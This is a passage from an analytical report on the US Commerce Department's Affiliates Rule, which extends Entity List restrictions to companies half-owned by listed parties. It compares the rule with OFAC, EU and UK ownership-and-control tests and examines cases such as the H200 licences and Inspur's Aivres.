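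A listed company's restrictions pass down to its subsidiaries, but not to its parent or sister companies. This is important for state groups, where listing one laboratory's company does not restrict the ministry or academy above it, or the academy's other companies. The guidelines in the rule still advise exporters to be careful with the parents of listed companies, partly because BIS may list those parents next.

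Some Entity List entries are addresses without a company name. BIS lists an address when large numbers of suspect companies operate from it, such as the office of a firm that registers companies for clients. A business at the address needs a licence for the items in the entry, but the restriction does not extend to its subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS reasoned that a company whose parent merely uses a registration agent's address may not present the same risk. The exception does not apply if BIS has also listed the parent by name.

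BIS left two of its own lists, the Unverified List and the list of parties under denial orders, out of the Affiliates Rule. The Unverified List contains companies whose receipt of goods BIS could not confirm, for reasons outside the US government's control. A failed check on one company does not show anything about its subsidiaries, so BIS did not extend the list to them. Denial orders, which take away a party's export privileges, already have a separate procedure for adding related companies. That procedure gives each company notice and a chance to respond, which the Affiliates Rule does not do before its restrictions apply.

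Troutman Pepper Locke adds that the rule does not extend lists kept by other departments, such as the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Other laws that refer to the Entity List may not cover the new affiliates either. For example, Treasury rules on American investment abroad prohibit some deals with companies "included on" the list. BIS's guidelines treat a covered affiliate as if it were listed, but it is unclear whether that treatment applies under another department's rules. An affiliate might therefore be unable to buy an American machine but still able to take American investment.

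### Licences and exclusions

An exporter can apply for a licence to sell to an affiliate. The applicant must name the restricted owners, give their ownership percentages and explain how it calculated them. If it cannot find the percentages, it must describe its search and explain why the search failed. BIS gave inconsistent instructions for the special purposes box on the form, where applicants should write "Affiliates rule" according to the regulation but "50 percent ownership rule" according to the answers that ArentFox Schiff summarises.

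If BIS reviews a licence application and finds that restricted companies own less than half of the customer, it returns the application with a note that no licence is needed. Troutman Pepper Locke sees this as a way to get an official ruling on ownership, but doubts that it would be practical in many cases because of BIS's backlog.

BIS expected the whole rule to produce only 245 more licence applications a year, 170 of them from the main change to the Entity List. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule newly covers about 20,000 companies in China alone. That is roughly one application a year for every 80 companies. The low number makes sense if most exporters would drop these customers instead of applying for a licence that BIS would probably refuse.

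An affiliate can also ask the End-User Review Committee to exclude it by changing its owner's entry, since it has no entry of its own. The committee can exempt one named affiliate or all of a listed company's affiliates if it decides that they pose no significant risk of diverting goods to the listed company. The request must be in writing and give reasons. A company with several listed owners may need changes to more than one entry.

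One agency can block an exclusion, just as it can block a removal from the list. BIS expected about 35 requests a year and had granted no exclusions when it issued the rule, according to Kaniecki and colleagues. Troutman Pepper Locke was more hopeful. It predicted that BIS would regularly overlook the rule's unintended effects on large groups, which would give harmless affiliates a good argument for an exclusion, especially if they had strong compliance programmes.

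Selling shares is simpler and quicker than asking for an exclusion, if a group can find a friendly buyer for 1 percent of a subsidiary. The test depends only on how much restricted companies own, so if they reduce their combined stake from 50 percent to 49, the subsidiary falls outside the rule without a request or a vote. It still carries a red flag, and the committee can still list it by name.

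### The temporary licence

The rule took effect at once, with some relief for business already under way. Goods that were on their way to a port on 29 September 2025 under an actual order could continue without a new licence if they arrived by 29 October. BIS also issued a temporary general licence, a standing permission that exporters could use without applying, for about 60 days. It covered two kinds of transaction involving unlisted affiliates:

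- Exports to, or transfers within, 45 mostly allied or partner countries and territories, including Germany, Japan, India, Singapore and Taiwan.
- Exports to almost any country if the affiliate was a joint venture with a company headquartered in the United States or one of those 45 places. The partner could not be listed or restricted through its own ownership. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria were excluded.

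Eligibility under the first part depended on where the goods were going, regardless of the owner's nationality. A listed Chinese company's wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore could keep receiving goods there, but its subsidiary in Shenzhen could not use this permission. Under the second part, a joint venture in Shenzhen could keep buying if its other owner was, for example, an unrestricted German manufacturer.

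The temporary licence lifted only the new requirements for affiliates of companies on the Entity List and the Military End-User List. An advanced chip that needed a licence for another reason still needed one. ArentFox Schiff also concluded that exporters could not use the temporary licence if a sanctioned party covered by the rule held any stake in the affiliate, because that owner's stricter terms would apply.

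BIS gave two end dates for the temporary licence, 28 November in the introduction to the rule and 1 December in the regulation itself. Davis Polk presumed that the later date would prevail. The conflict had no effect because the suspension began on 10 November, before either date. Both dates have now passed. If the rule returns in January 2027 with its text unchanged, the licence will already have expired, and joint ventures and affiliates in allied countries will have no transition period unless BIS sets a new one.

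## What an exporter must find out about a buyer's owners

Getting a complete chart of a customer's owners is much harder than applying the Affiliates Rule to it, which is mostly arithmetic. The exporter bears the risk if the chart is wrong.

### Strict liability and Red Flag 29

Liability is strict, so an exporter that ships without a required licence violates the rule even if it made an honest mistake about one shareholder. What the exporter knew affects the penalty, and matters more in a criminal case, because prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful.

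In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from evidence that a person deliberately avoided the facts. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by choosing not to ask about a buyer's shareholders.

The Affiliates Rule added Red Flag 29 to BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a set of warning signs for exporters. It applies when an exporter has knowledge that at least one owner of a foreign party to the sale is on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, or is restricted through its own owners. The exporter must then find out what percentage those owners hold. If it can't, it must get whatever licence a sale to those owners would require, unless a licence exception is available. This duty is binding because BIS also wrote it into the regulations.

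Red Flag 29 doesn't mention owners under Treasury sanctions. Strict liability still applies to sales to companies that the relevant sanctioned parties half own.

### Four situations

A compliance table that BIS published with the rule separates four situations involving foreign buyers:

| What the exporter finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| The buyer is listed, or is a branch or sales office of a listed company | Follow the terms of the entry, whichever foreign country the goods are going to |
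| Restricted companies own at least half of the buyer | Treat the sale as a sale to those owners, on the strictest owner's terms |
| A listed company owns some of the buyer, but the exporter cannot determine how much | Find the percentage, or get any licence that a sale to the listed owner would require |
| There is no sign of a listed owner | Carry out checks that match the risk. The exporter may then ship, but is liable if restricted companies do own half |

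In the third situation, a stake of unknown size has the same effect as a 50 percent stake. Suppose a listed company owns 10 percent of a battery maker, but the exporter can establish only that the listed company is a shareholder. The exporter then needs a licence on the same terms as for a sale to the listed company itself. If the exporter could document the 10 percent, the rule would not require a licence, although a significant minority stake still calls for further checks on where the goods are going. BIS took this approach partly because it worried that listed companies would hide the size of their stakes.

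A second exporter that never discovered the shareholder could sell to the same battery maker without breaking the rule, since the true stake is below half. An incomplete search can therefore leave an exporter worse off than no search. But an exporter cannot know before searching whether a stake is below half. If the listed company owned 60 percent, the second exporter would have broken the rule, and if it had deliberately avoided looking, BIS could treat it as having known.

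BIS says exporters have an "affirmative responsibility" to know who owns the foreign companies they deal with, and must have a risk-based compliance programme. It does not say how much searching is enough, so even a careful company may be unsure whether it has done enough, though thorough records of the search may reduce the penalty for a mistake. Freight forwarders and banks involved in the sale may have duties of their own.

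The ownership test is suspended, but a seller still can't ignore a known affiliate. Kharon points to BIS guidance for sellers who know that goods are going to a listed company's subsidiary, parent or sister company. BIS encourages them to take extra steps to make sure the goods don't end up with the listed company.

### Why a name search is not enough

BIS accepts that the Consolidated Screening List would no longer be complete under the Affiliates Rule, because it would not include companies restricted only through their owners. A buyer could therefore be restricted even if a search of the list found no match.

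BIS did not publish a list of the affiliates it was restricting. It said it might issue guidance about particular companies, as the Treasury does, or add some of them to the Entity List. If it found while reviewing an application that a company was outside the rule, it might also say so in an answer on its website.

BIS expected the work to be manageable because companies should already be tracing owners to comply with Treasury sanctions. This is reasonable for banks and multinationals, which have the staff and software, but they have been looking for owners under Treasury sanctions. They may never have checked whether Hikvision owns part of a Chinese customer. A small exporter of machine parts may have no system for tracing owners.

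BIS also suggested using private firms that already calculate ownership percentages. Kharon, which sells screening data, has a commercial interest in a rule that makes such data necessary. Its product may still be useful, but no data firm can reliably identify a shareholder missing from the records it uses.

### What company records reveal

China's public company register, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, generally lists a limited liability company's shareholders and the capital each has committed, which is often enough to work out each one's percentage stake. It is less useful for a joint-stock company, because it lists the founding shareholders but does not track later share transfers in the same way.

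The register uses Chinese names, and a company may have several English ones, so the exporter must first check that it has found the right company. Each company's 18-character registration code helps because it stays the same when the name changes.

Publicly traded companies disclose more. In China they regularly report their ten largest shareholders and name whoever ultimately controls them. Their filings can also reveal connections between other companies, as Hygon's prospectus did when it named former Sugon managers as partners in the same investment vehicle. But a top-ten list can omit smaller restricted shareholders, whose stakes still count towards the 50 percent.

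An exporter often cannot trace ownership through the British Virgin Islands or the Cayman Islands using public records, because neither place opens companies' shareholder registers to the public. Hong Kong and Singapore let the public look up registered shareholders, but a registered shareholder may be holding the shares for somebody else, and the next company up the chain may be offshore. C4ADS cites Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, as an example of opaque ownership.

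Chinese company records have also become harder to access from abroad. In 2023 Wind, a major Chinese financial data service, restricted overseas users' access to some of them. In the rule, BIS acknowledged the wider problem of "limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions". An exporter also needs current records, because a shareholding chart that was right when the customer signed the contract may be wrong by the time the goods ship.

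Because of these gaps, the rule works better against partly hidden stakes than completely hidden ones. If the exporter knows that the buyer has a listed shareholder but not the size of its stake, Red Flag 29 stops the sale until the exporter finds the percentage or gets any licence it needs. If a nominee hides the shareholder, the exporter may see nothing wrong and ship. BIS can penalise the exporter only after the buyer has received the goods.

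### Counting companies and counting forms

Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule newly covers about 20,000 companies in China. To make such an estimate, a researcher has to match the Entity List against shareholder records and follow the stakes down from one company to the next. The result depends on how complete the records are, how many levels the researcher follows and whether dormant companies are counted. A data firm that publishes a large total is also advertising its services, though this does not make the total wrong.

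BIS forecasts 245 more licence applications and 35 more requests for exclusion a year, but these numbers don't show how many companies the rule covers. A covered company might lead several suppliers to apply, or none if it never buys anything subject to the EAR. Neither the forecast nor the 20,000 figure includes the customers that exporters would have to investigate before finding that the rule did not cover them, and there could be far more of those.

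BIS estimated that an application takes 29.4 minutes and a request to change an entry takes 15 hours. At those rates, 245 applications would take about 120 hours and 35 requests would take 525, for a total of about 645 hours a year for all the world's exporters and affiliates combined. That can't be a serious estimate of the time needed to comply, since most of the work would be tracing shareholders for sales that never lead to an application.

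The forecast also looks approximate. BIS published a total of 245 applications, but its predictions for each part of the rule add up to 260, or 250 after subtracting the ten it expected the temporary licence to save in the first year.

BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, as export control law allows. Officials did not class it as a "significant regulatory action", and BIS did not have to analyse its effect on small businesses. The public could comment under docket number BIS-2025-0017 until 29 October 2025, a month after the rule took effect.

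BIS invited comments on any aspect of the rule, but its specific questions were about making it stricter. It asked whether to lower the threshold and whether to extend the rule to the Unverified List and denial orders. A lower threshold would cover more affiliates. It would also make exporters responsible for finding smaller shareholdings, which public filings are more likely to omit.

### What the government can check

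When an exporter applies for a licence because it cannot find out how large a stake is, BIS has to deal with the problem, so it matters whether BIS can learn more about a Chinese buyer than the exporter can. The recent licences for Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, are a useful test because the chip needs a licence for any buyer in China. BIS could therefore examine the parties named in each application before any chips were shipped.

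In January 2026, BIS opened chips including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to case-by-case review, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). One condition, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), was that the Chinese purchaser had adopted export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers. BIS was therefore relying partly on the buyer's own checks.

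On 12 November 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on two congressional tax committees, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about these licences. They said Commerce had approved sales to Chinese companies with government and military ties, including "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). A cutout is an intermediary that conceals who is behind a deal.

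The letter offers no evidence of its own for this claim, but its footnote cites a New York Times article of 7 November, which Times of AI's *NYT: U.S. Cleared Nvidia H200s for Chinese Firms With Empty Offices* (2026) summarises. The article was about New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that Commerce had approved to assemble H200 chips into servers. Its listed address, in a Beijing industrial park, was an unfinished shell. The company was not in the building directory, and the park's management had no record of it.

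Corporate records connected two of New Matrix's main owners to companies associated with Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS listed in 2024. Two analysts told the Times they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper. In September the Times had reported that another approved company, Maginfra, had an apparently unused office. Analysts linked Maginfra to Inspur.

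The letter's claims are somewhat stronger than this evidence supports. Reporters found empty offices and suspicious connections, and the analysts thought New Matrix might be a front, but nobody has publicly established whom either company was acting for. A server assembler needs premises, so an empty office at its listed address is a good reason to find out where they are before approving a licence, although a young company can be registered in one place and work in another. The approval reported for New Matrix was for assembly, so another company would presumably have used the finished servers.

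A week after the letter, a different committee, House Foreign Affairs, released some of the licensing records. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 4,000 for BYD. The Times of AI summary had put BYD's approval at tens of thousands of chips, so the summary's other details also need some caution.

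Mast, the committee's chairman, said that Nvidia's applications named both New Matrix and Maginfra, which he called fake companies. But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that he said only that it would be a serious concern "if" BIS had approved the sales. His statement therefore supports the claim that Nvidia proposed using the two firms, but the claim that Commerce approved them depends on the Times's reporting. The committee also said that every Nvidia and AMD application listed the risk of diversion as low.

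BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and later told CNBC that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year, that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Neither BIS nor Nvidia explained the empty offices in these replies. Liza Tobin, a former White House director for China, doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was checking properly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

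An approval does not prove that any chips arrived. The committee's records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" in May 2026. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Sales evidently grew later, since Nvidia reported in November that H200 and related chips had earned $2.4 billion in revenue from China in a quarter. It is unclear whether New Matrix or Maginfra handled any of these chips.

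BIS may also have had too few people to check thoroughly. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff* cites Bloomberg's finding that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff. Kessler was insisting on personally examining nearly every application. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. If that is right, more staff would not have solved the whole problem. BIS says it hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026, but enforcement is a different job from reviewing licences.

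Insiders also told CBS News that smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce" (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). Like much of the reporting on BIS's internal decisions, this relies on unnamed sources.

Even complete shareholder records might not have shown that the Affiliates Rule covered New Matrix. The reported connection is that two of its owners also appear in the records of companies linked to Wise Road, which does not make Wise Road a shareholder in New Matrix. If the two owners hold the shares for themselves and neither is restricted, their stakes do not count towards the 50 percent, however closely they work with Wise Road.

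## Owning half of a company and controlling it

The Affiliates Rule is based on share ownership, but anyone behind a company like New Matrix may not need to hold any shares. A person can run a company without owning half of it, or own half without running it. Sanctions officials in the United States, the EU and Britain have dealt with this difference between ownership and control for years, and their experience is the best available evidence of how owners respond to a 50 percent threshold.

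### Four kinds of power over a company

Ownership means holding shares, which carry a claim on the company's profits and value. Voting control is the power to win shareholder votes, especially those that elect directors. Contractual control comes from an agreement that lets someone direct the company without holding its shares. Practical influence needs no legal right, because managers may do what a big customer, a lender or an official wants if refusing would harm them too much.

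A company can separate ownership from voting control by issuing shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each carries ten votes while the other 90 carry one each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 percent, but only a tenth of the profits.

Four hypothetical cases show what this means for BIS's test:

- A listed company owns 34 percent of a server maker and has the right to appoint four of its seven directors. It can run the business, but the server maker is unrestricted unless other restricted owners hold another 16 percent.
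- An engineer holds 60 percent of a trading company but has secretly agreed to vote as a listed company directs and to pass on the dividends. The listed company arguably owns those shares indirectly, so the rule may well apply. An exporter reading the share register would see only the engineer.
- A toolmaker sells nearly everything it makes to one listed chipmaker, which owns none of it. The chipmaker can largely decide what the toolmaker develops next, yet the rule does not apply.
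- A state fund that BIS has not listed owns 30 percent of each of five chip companies and steers them towards a common plan. If BIS lists one of the five, the other four stay free to buy. Even if BIS listed the fund, its 30 percent would be too little to restrict them.

Mergers and changes to a company's articles need two-thirds of the votes in China, so a shareholder with more than a third can block them, even without seats on the board. Inspur owns about 34 percent of its main server business.

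Contractual control is also common among Chinese technology companies. Because China limits foreign ownership of internet businesses, companies such as Alibaba and Baidu sell shares abroad through a Cayman Islands company. The Cayman company owns no shares in some of the Chinese businesses it runs. Chinese individuals hold those shares, while contracts give the Cayman company the businesses' profits and the power to direct them. If BIS listed such a Cayman company, the wording of the Affiliates Rule would seem not to cover those businesses, unless BIS counted the contracts as indirect ownership.

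### Where the 50 percent came from

BIS took its threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most American financial sanctions. When OFAC "blocks" a person, Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to that person and stop dealing with it. OFAC therefore had to decide when a company's property counts as belonging to its shareholder.

OFAC's *Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property Are Blocked* (2008) states that a blocked person has an interest in all the property of any entity "in which it owns, directly or indirectly, a 50% or greater interest". This wording counted each owner separately. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property Are Blocked* (2014) extended the rule to any entity that one or more blocked persons own "in the aggregate, directly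 or indirectly, 50 percent or more". The revised rule therefore covers a company owned 30 percent by one blocked person and 25 percent by another, which the 2008 wording did not.

Neither version made control part of the general test, though both mentioned programmes, such as those for Cuba and Sudan, under which control could be enough. Both also advised caution with companies that a blocked person controls without owning a majority, because OFAC might sanction those companies later.

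BIS adopted the 2014 test almost unchanged for a different purpose. Sanctions target property, so it makes sense to ask how much of a company belongs to the sanctioned person. BIS acknowledged that export rules "are not focused on property" and that its concern was affiliates that might pass goods to their listed owners. Someone who gives orders to a company's managers can have its machines handed over, but a claim on half of its profits does not confer that power, so ownership is only a rough sign of the risk that concerns BIS. BIS defended the fifty-percent figure mainly on the practical ground that a lower one would have been more work for exporters.

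### The European and British tests

EU sanctions use a similar ownership threshold. Guidance from the Council of the European Union (2024) defines ownership as "possession of 50% or more of the proprietary rights" of an entity, or a majority interest in it. The 2018 version set the threshold at more than 50 percent, according to Hogan Lovells' *EM System CJEU elaborates on presumption of control of non-designated entities*. The 2024 guidance also lists eight signs of control, any one of which is enough unless someone shows otherwise. They include the power to appoint most of the board, the right to use the company's assets, and dominant influence in practice, for example through a front company.

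*The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* set out Britain's test. A sanctioned person, P, owns or controls a company, C, if P holds "more than 50%" of its shares or votes, or has the right to appoint or remove most of its directors. P also meets the test if it is reasonable to expect that P could, "if P chose to", in most cases or in significant respects "achieve the result that affairs of C are conducted in accordance with P's wishes", even if P has never tried to do so.

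| | OFAC | EU | UK | BIS Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | 50% or more | 50% or more, or a majority interest | More than 50% of shares or votes | 50% or more |
| Separate owners' stakes added together | Yes | Yes, in principle | Not normally | Yes |
| Control without a majority | A reason for caution | Enough, unless rebutted | Enough | A red flag |

In 2020 the EU sanctioned a Belarusian who owned exactly half of EM System, a Lithuanian company, and several banks then froze the company's money, according to Global Sanctions' *EU Court of Justice judgment on ownership and control* (2026). In March 2026 the EU's highest court held that a 50 percent shareholder is presumed to control a company's funds, but that the company must have a chance to prove otherwise.

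If OFAC had blocked the same man, his 50 percent stake would have been enough to block the company too, whether or not he ran it. In Britain the stake would have fallen just short of the ownership threshold, so the authorities would have had to show control through voting rights, board rights or some other means. The server maker with a 34 percent shareholder would be outside the OFAC and BIS tests, but the shareholder's right to appoint four of seven directors would put it inside the British test and, unless the presumption of control were rebutted, the European one.

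### How sanctioned owners reacted

Two of the clearest cases began on 6 April 2018, when the United States sanctioned the Russian billionaires Viktor Vekselberg and Oleg Deripaska. Vekselberg owned about 63 percent of Sulzer, a Swiss engineering company. Within days, Sulzer got the US Treasury's permission and bought back enough of his shares to reduce his stake to just under 49 percent.

Deripaska's energy and metals group, En+, was itself under sanctions, and he owned about 70 percent of it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on En+ in January 2019, after he had cut his stake to just under 45 percent. The Treasury also barred him from voting more than 35 percent of the shares and required most of the directors to be independent. When it negotiated case by case, the Treasury treated a stake below 50 percent as insufficient without limits on control.

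Other owners passed shares to people they knew. Kharon's *Divestments of Companies Owned by Sanctioned Russian Billionaire Test Treasury's 50 Percent Rule* found that past and current managers of Vekselberg's group, Renova, had taken over shares in several of his companies. Mikhail Fridman gave up control of at least three British companies two days after the EU sanctioned him in 2022, according to filings that NDTV reported. The shares went to a former employee of his investment firm. Britain had not yet sanctioned him, so he could still transfer them.

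OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes how Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four trust-like foundations in Liechtenstein, one for each of his minor children. The United States sanctioned Potanin in December 2022. In June 2024 it sanctioned the company and the foundations on the ground that he controlled them. OFAC had already stopped the foundations from moving money through American banks. It did not need to rely on a 50 percent test, because it concluded that Potanin still had an interest in the foundations.

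These prominent cases may not be typical, but there is some broader evidence. A study of Russian billionaires by Shvetsova, summarised by Russia.Post, found that American sanctions, especially combined with European ones, were the most likely to lead owners to transfer assets to associates or trusts. Research involving Jinhwan Kim found that the share of oligarch-linked companies incorporated in tax havens rose from 5 percent in 2009 to 30 percent in 2023, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs*. Sanctions may explain only part of that rise, because it is measured from five years before the first big round of sanctions over Ukraine and rich people have other reasons to use tax havens.

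Neither finding shows how many owners stopped just below 50 percent, and it would now be hard to count them. OpenSanctions (2025) found that Russia's company register had hidden many ownership records of sanctioned companies. In January 2022 the register named two owners of one holding company, but since December 2024 it has marked both records "restricted".

### When OFAC looked past the shares

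OFAC has responded by treating some transfers as if they had never happened. Its 2026 advisory defines a sham transaction as one in which a blocked person gives up property only on paper. The warning signs include a price no independent buyer would get, a sale to a relative or close associate, a transfer shortly before or after the sanctions, and a former owner who is still involved. No single sign is decisive, and a sale at market value between unrelated parties suggests that the transfer is real.

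Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes three cases from 2025 that preceded the advisory. OFAC fined the venture capital firm GVA Capital $216 million for managing an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian billionaire, through his nephew. The private equity firm IPI Partners settled for $11.5 million over money that its executives knew came from Kerimov. A lawyer who had looked after a trust connected to a sanctioned Russian settled for about $1.1 million. All three had legal advice that the investment or trust was not blocked, and in the two Kerimov cases that advice rested on the 50 percent test. The advice did not protect them because OFAC found that they knew, or should have known, who was really involved.

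Davis Polk argues that the advisory erodes the "bright line" between ownership and control. That seems right in practice, but OFAC can argue that the ownership test is formally unchanged. It has always defined an interest in property very broadly, so it can say that Kerimov still had an interest in the shares. This approach is also slow. OFAC sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018 but did not block Heritage Trust, which held more than $1 billion for him, until June 2022.

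### What carries over to Chinese technology companies

Both the incentive and the method carry over. Vekselberg's managers took over his shares much as a firm represented by a former Sugon executive took over Sugon's stake in Suma. No fifty-percent rule applied to the Entity List when Sugon sold, so companies may cut a visible tie to reassure suppliers even when the law does not require it.

Selling shares is easier for a Chinese company on the Entity List than for a Russian whose assets OFAC has blocked. OFAC does not recognise unauthorised transfers of blocked property that is in the United States or held by Americans. The Entity List does not freeze assets, and selling shares in a Chinese subsidiary to a Chinese buyer is not an export, so the seller generally needs no permission from BIS, though Chinese law may require approval for the sale of state assets. Chinese rules also allow one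 state body to transfer shares to another without payment. A state company on the Entity List could therefore give a subsidiary to a sister company that is not on it, and the same ministry would still control both.

Sanctioned billionaires and blacklisted chipmakers also own companies for different reasons. A sanctioned billionaire is trying to keep his wealth, so a real sale defeats much of the purpose, and he has good reason to keep a secret claim on the asset. A blacklisted chipmaker may want only to use a machine or to get the knowledge engineers gain from it. It could genuinely sell all its shares in an affiliate at a fair price and still get what it needs through a supply contract or joint research. OFAC's warning signs would not catch that sale because they are signs of a sham, and the sale is real.

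The pressure to restructure is weaker, however, because a listing harms a company much less than blocking does. An affiliate that buys few items subject to the EAR has little reason to change its shareholders. The Russian cases show that owners can get under a threshold quickly, but not how many Chinese companies would do so.

### A lower threshold

BIS asked whether the threshold should be lower but did not propose a figure. One candidate is 25 percent, which the US Department of Energy has used to decide which battery companies count as controlled by China and a few other countries.

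The argument for a lower threshold is that it makes the rule harder to avoid. The owner of a wholly owned subsidiary must sell just over half of it to fall below 50 percent, but more than three-quarters to fall below 25 percent. It must then find friendly buyers for the larger stake or let strangers hold most of the votes. A 25 percent threshold would also restrict the server maker whose 34 percent shareholder appoints the board, without requiring anyone to investigate the board. It would not address nominees, contracts or dependent suppliers, and some owners would presumably reduce their stakes to 24 percent.

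Other investors would bear much of the burden of a lower threshold. Because BIS applies the test afresh at each level, a lower threshold would reach companies with very little connection to the listed owner. Suppose a listed company owns 25 percent of one firm, which owns 25 percent of a second, which owns 25 percent of a third. A 25 percent threshold would restrict all three, although less than 2 percent of the third firm's profits would go to the listed company. Under the present 50 percent threshold, the listed company's share of a restricted firm at the end of a chain that long is at least 12.5 percent. A lower threshold would also give exporters many more small shareholdings to find.

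### A control test

BIS worries that a listed company can tell another company what to do with its goods, and a control test addresses that worry more directly than an ownership threshold does. The EU guidance covers attempts to get around a percentage threshold. It treats a transfer of shares close to a sanctions listing as a reason to investigate, even if the transfer is small and takes the seller just under the threshold. Other reasons include a new owner who is a former employee and an option to buy the company back on easy terms. Sugon's sale of its Suma stake, a month after its listing, would probably have prompted questions under this guidance, but investigators would still have needed to show that Sugon could direct Suma.

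British experience shows how such a test can burden companies. The UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) asked companies about the test in February 2026. OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) explains that proof that a sanctioned person has not exercised control does not necessarily clear a company, because the person may still be able to do so. Firms complained that they did not know what evidence to look for, and some avoid doubtful business altogether. OFSI's *Ownership and control* summarises the 42 responses. The difficulty arose most often under the Russia sanctions and in cases involving trusts, political connections or links to a state. Respondents reported paying for outside lawyers and extra checks, and delaying decisions. They had a reason to stress these burdens, but their complaint is plausible given how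 the test is worded.

Links to the state would make a control test a particular problem in China. In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), the English Court of Appeal remarked that the British test, taken literally, might mean that President Putin controlled every company in Russia. The British government then issued guidance rejecting that presumption. An American test with similar wording would raise the same question about the Chinese state and the Communist Party, which has committees inside many private companies. Read broadly, the test would restrict so much of China's economy that naming individual companies on the Entity List would be largely unnecessary.

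Strict liability would make the uncertainty worse. An exporter can add up shareholdings, but it would have to guess whether one company controls another. Under the EU guidance, people are not liable if they neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect that they were breaking the rules. A fair control test for exports would need similar protection.

OFSI says the British government is considering moving closer to the American model by adding owners' stakes together and changing its threshold to "50% or more". These changes would leave the control test in place.

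For now BIS combines a fixed percentage with discretion. A minority stake can raise a red flag, but BIS does not say how large the stake must be. Overlapping board members and other signs of control can also raise one, and the End-User Review Committee can list an affiliate by name.

This seems a sensible division of work, because the government can use intelligence that an exporter will never see, and publishing a name gives every exporter the same information. The committee also does not need to prove control, so a control test would add little to its powers. But the committee is slow. It could have listed Suma and Nettrix on the grounds of risk years before it did, without relying on an ownership percentage.

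## Inspur, Aivres and Megaspeed tested against the rule

BIS put the Chinese server maker Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023. Inspur's California business stayed off the list, renamed itself Aivres and exported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia machines to Southeast Asia. Many of them went to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business. On the public evidence, the Affiliates Rule would not have restricted Aivres or Megaspeed even if it had been in force the whole time.

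### A listed parent and a new name

Inspur is a group of companies headed by Inspur Group. Most of its server business belongs to Inspur Electronic Information Industry (Inspur Electronic), whose shares trade on the Shenzhen stock exchange. In early 2023, Inspur Electronic's American arm was a distribution company called Inspur Systems.

Asia Times traced the American company through Inspur Electronic's filings. The interim report of August 2023, five months after BIS listed Inspur Group, called its wholly owned American unit Aivres Systems. A House committee later urged BIS to trace the ownership of sanctioned companies. The annual report published in April 2024 did not mention Aivres or any American operations. This sequence could suggest that Inspur Electronic was hiding the connection, but it might also have stopped mentioning Aivres because it no longer owned the company.

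The New York Times investigated Aivres in September 2026. According to a summary of that investigation by the Indian news agency IANS, *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), the company kept the same offices and workforce after changing its name and continued to serve its parent's global business.

The new name made no legal difference, because BIS had not listed the company under the old one. But an exporter or bank screening its customers for "Inspur" would no longer get a near-match, and BIS treats near-matches as a red flag. The change is very unlikely to have confused Nvidia, which lists Aivres as an "elite" partner, the highest tier of its partnership programme (Faisal 2026, *CBS Investigation*).

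### Six subsidiaries, without Aivres

On 25 March 2025, two years after listing the parent, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed six more Inspur companies: Inspur Electronic, Inspur Software, a Beijing company, two in Hong Kong and Inspur Taiwan. BIS said they had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American items. It set a licensing policy of denial for all six and added a footnote to their entries that brings specified foreign-made goods under US control.

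BIS had clearly thought about names, since its entry for Inspur Electronic lists eight aliases. Some look like machine translations. Inspur's Chinese name, Langchao, means "wave", and the aliases include "Wave Electronic Information Industry" and "Chao Chao Electronic Information Industry".

Aivres was not among the companies BIS added. This is a loophole, as press accounts say, but BIS may have left Aivres out because the law cited in the notice authorises a list of "foreign persons and end uses", and Aivres is a Californian company. BIS can take away an American company's export privileges with a denial order, but it normally needs a violation, or good reason to expect one.

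### What the trade records can establish

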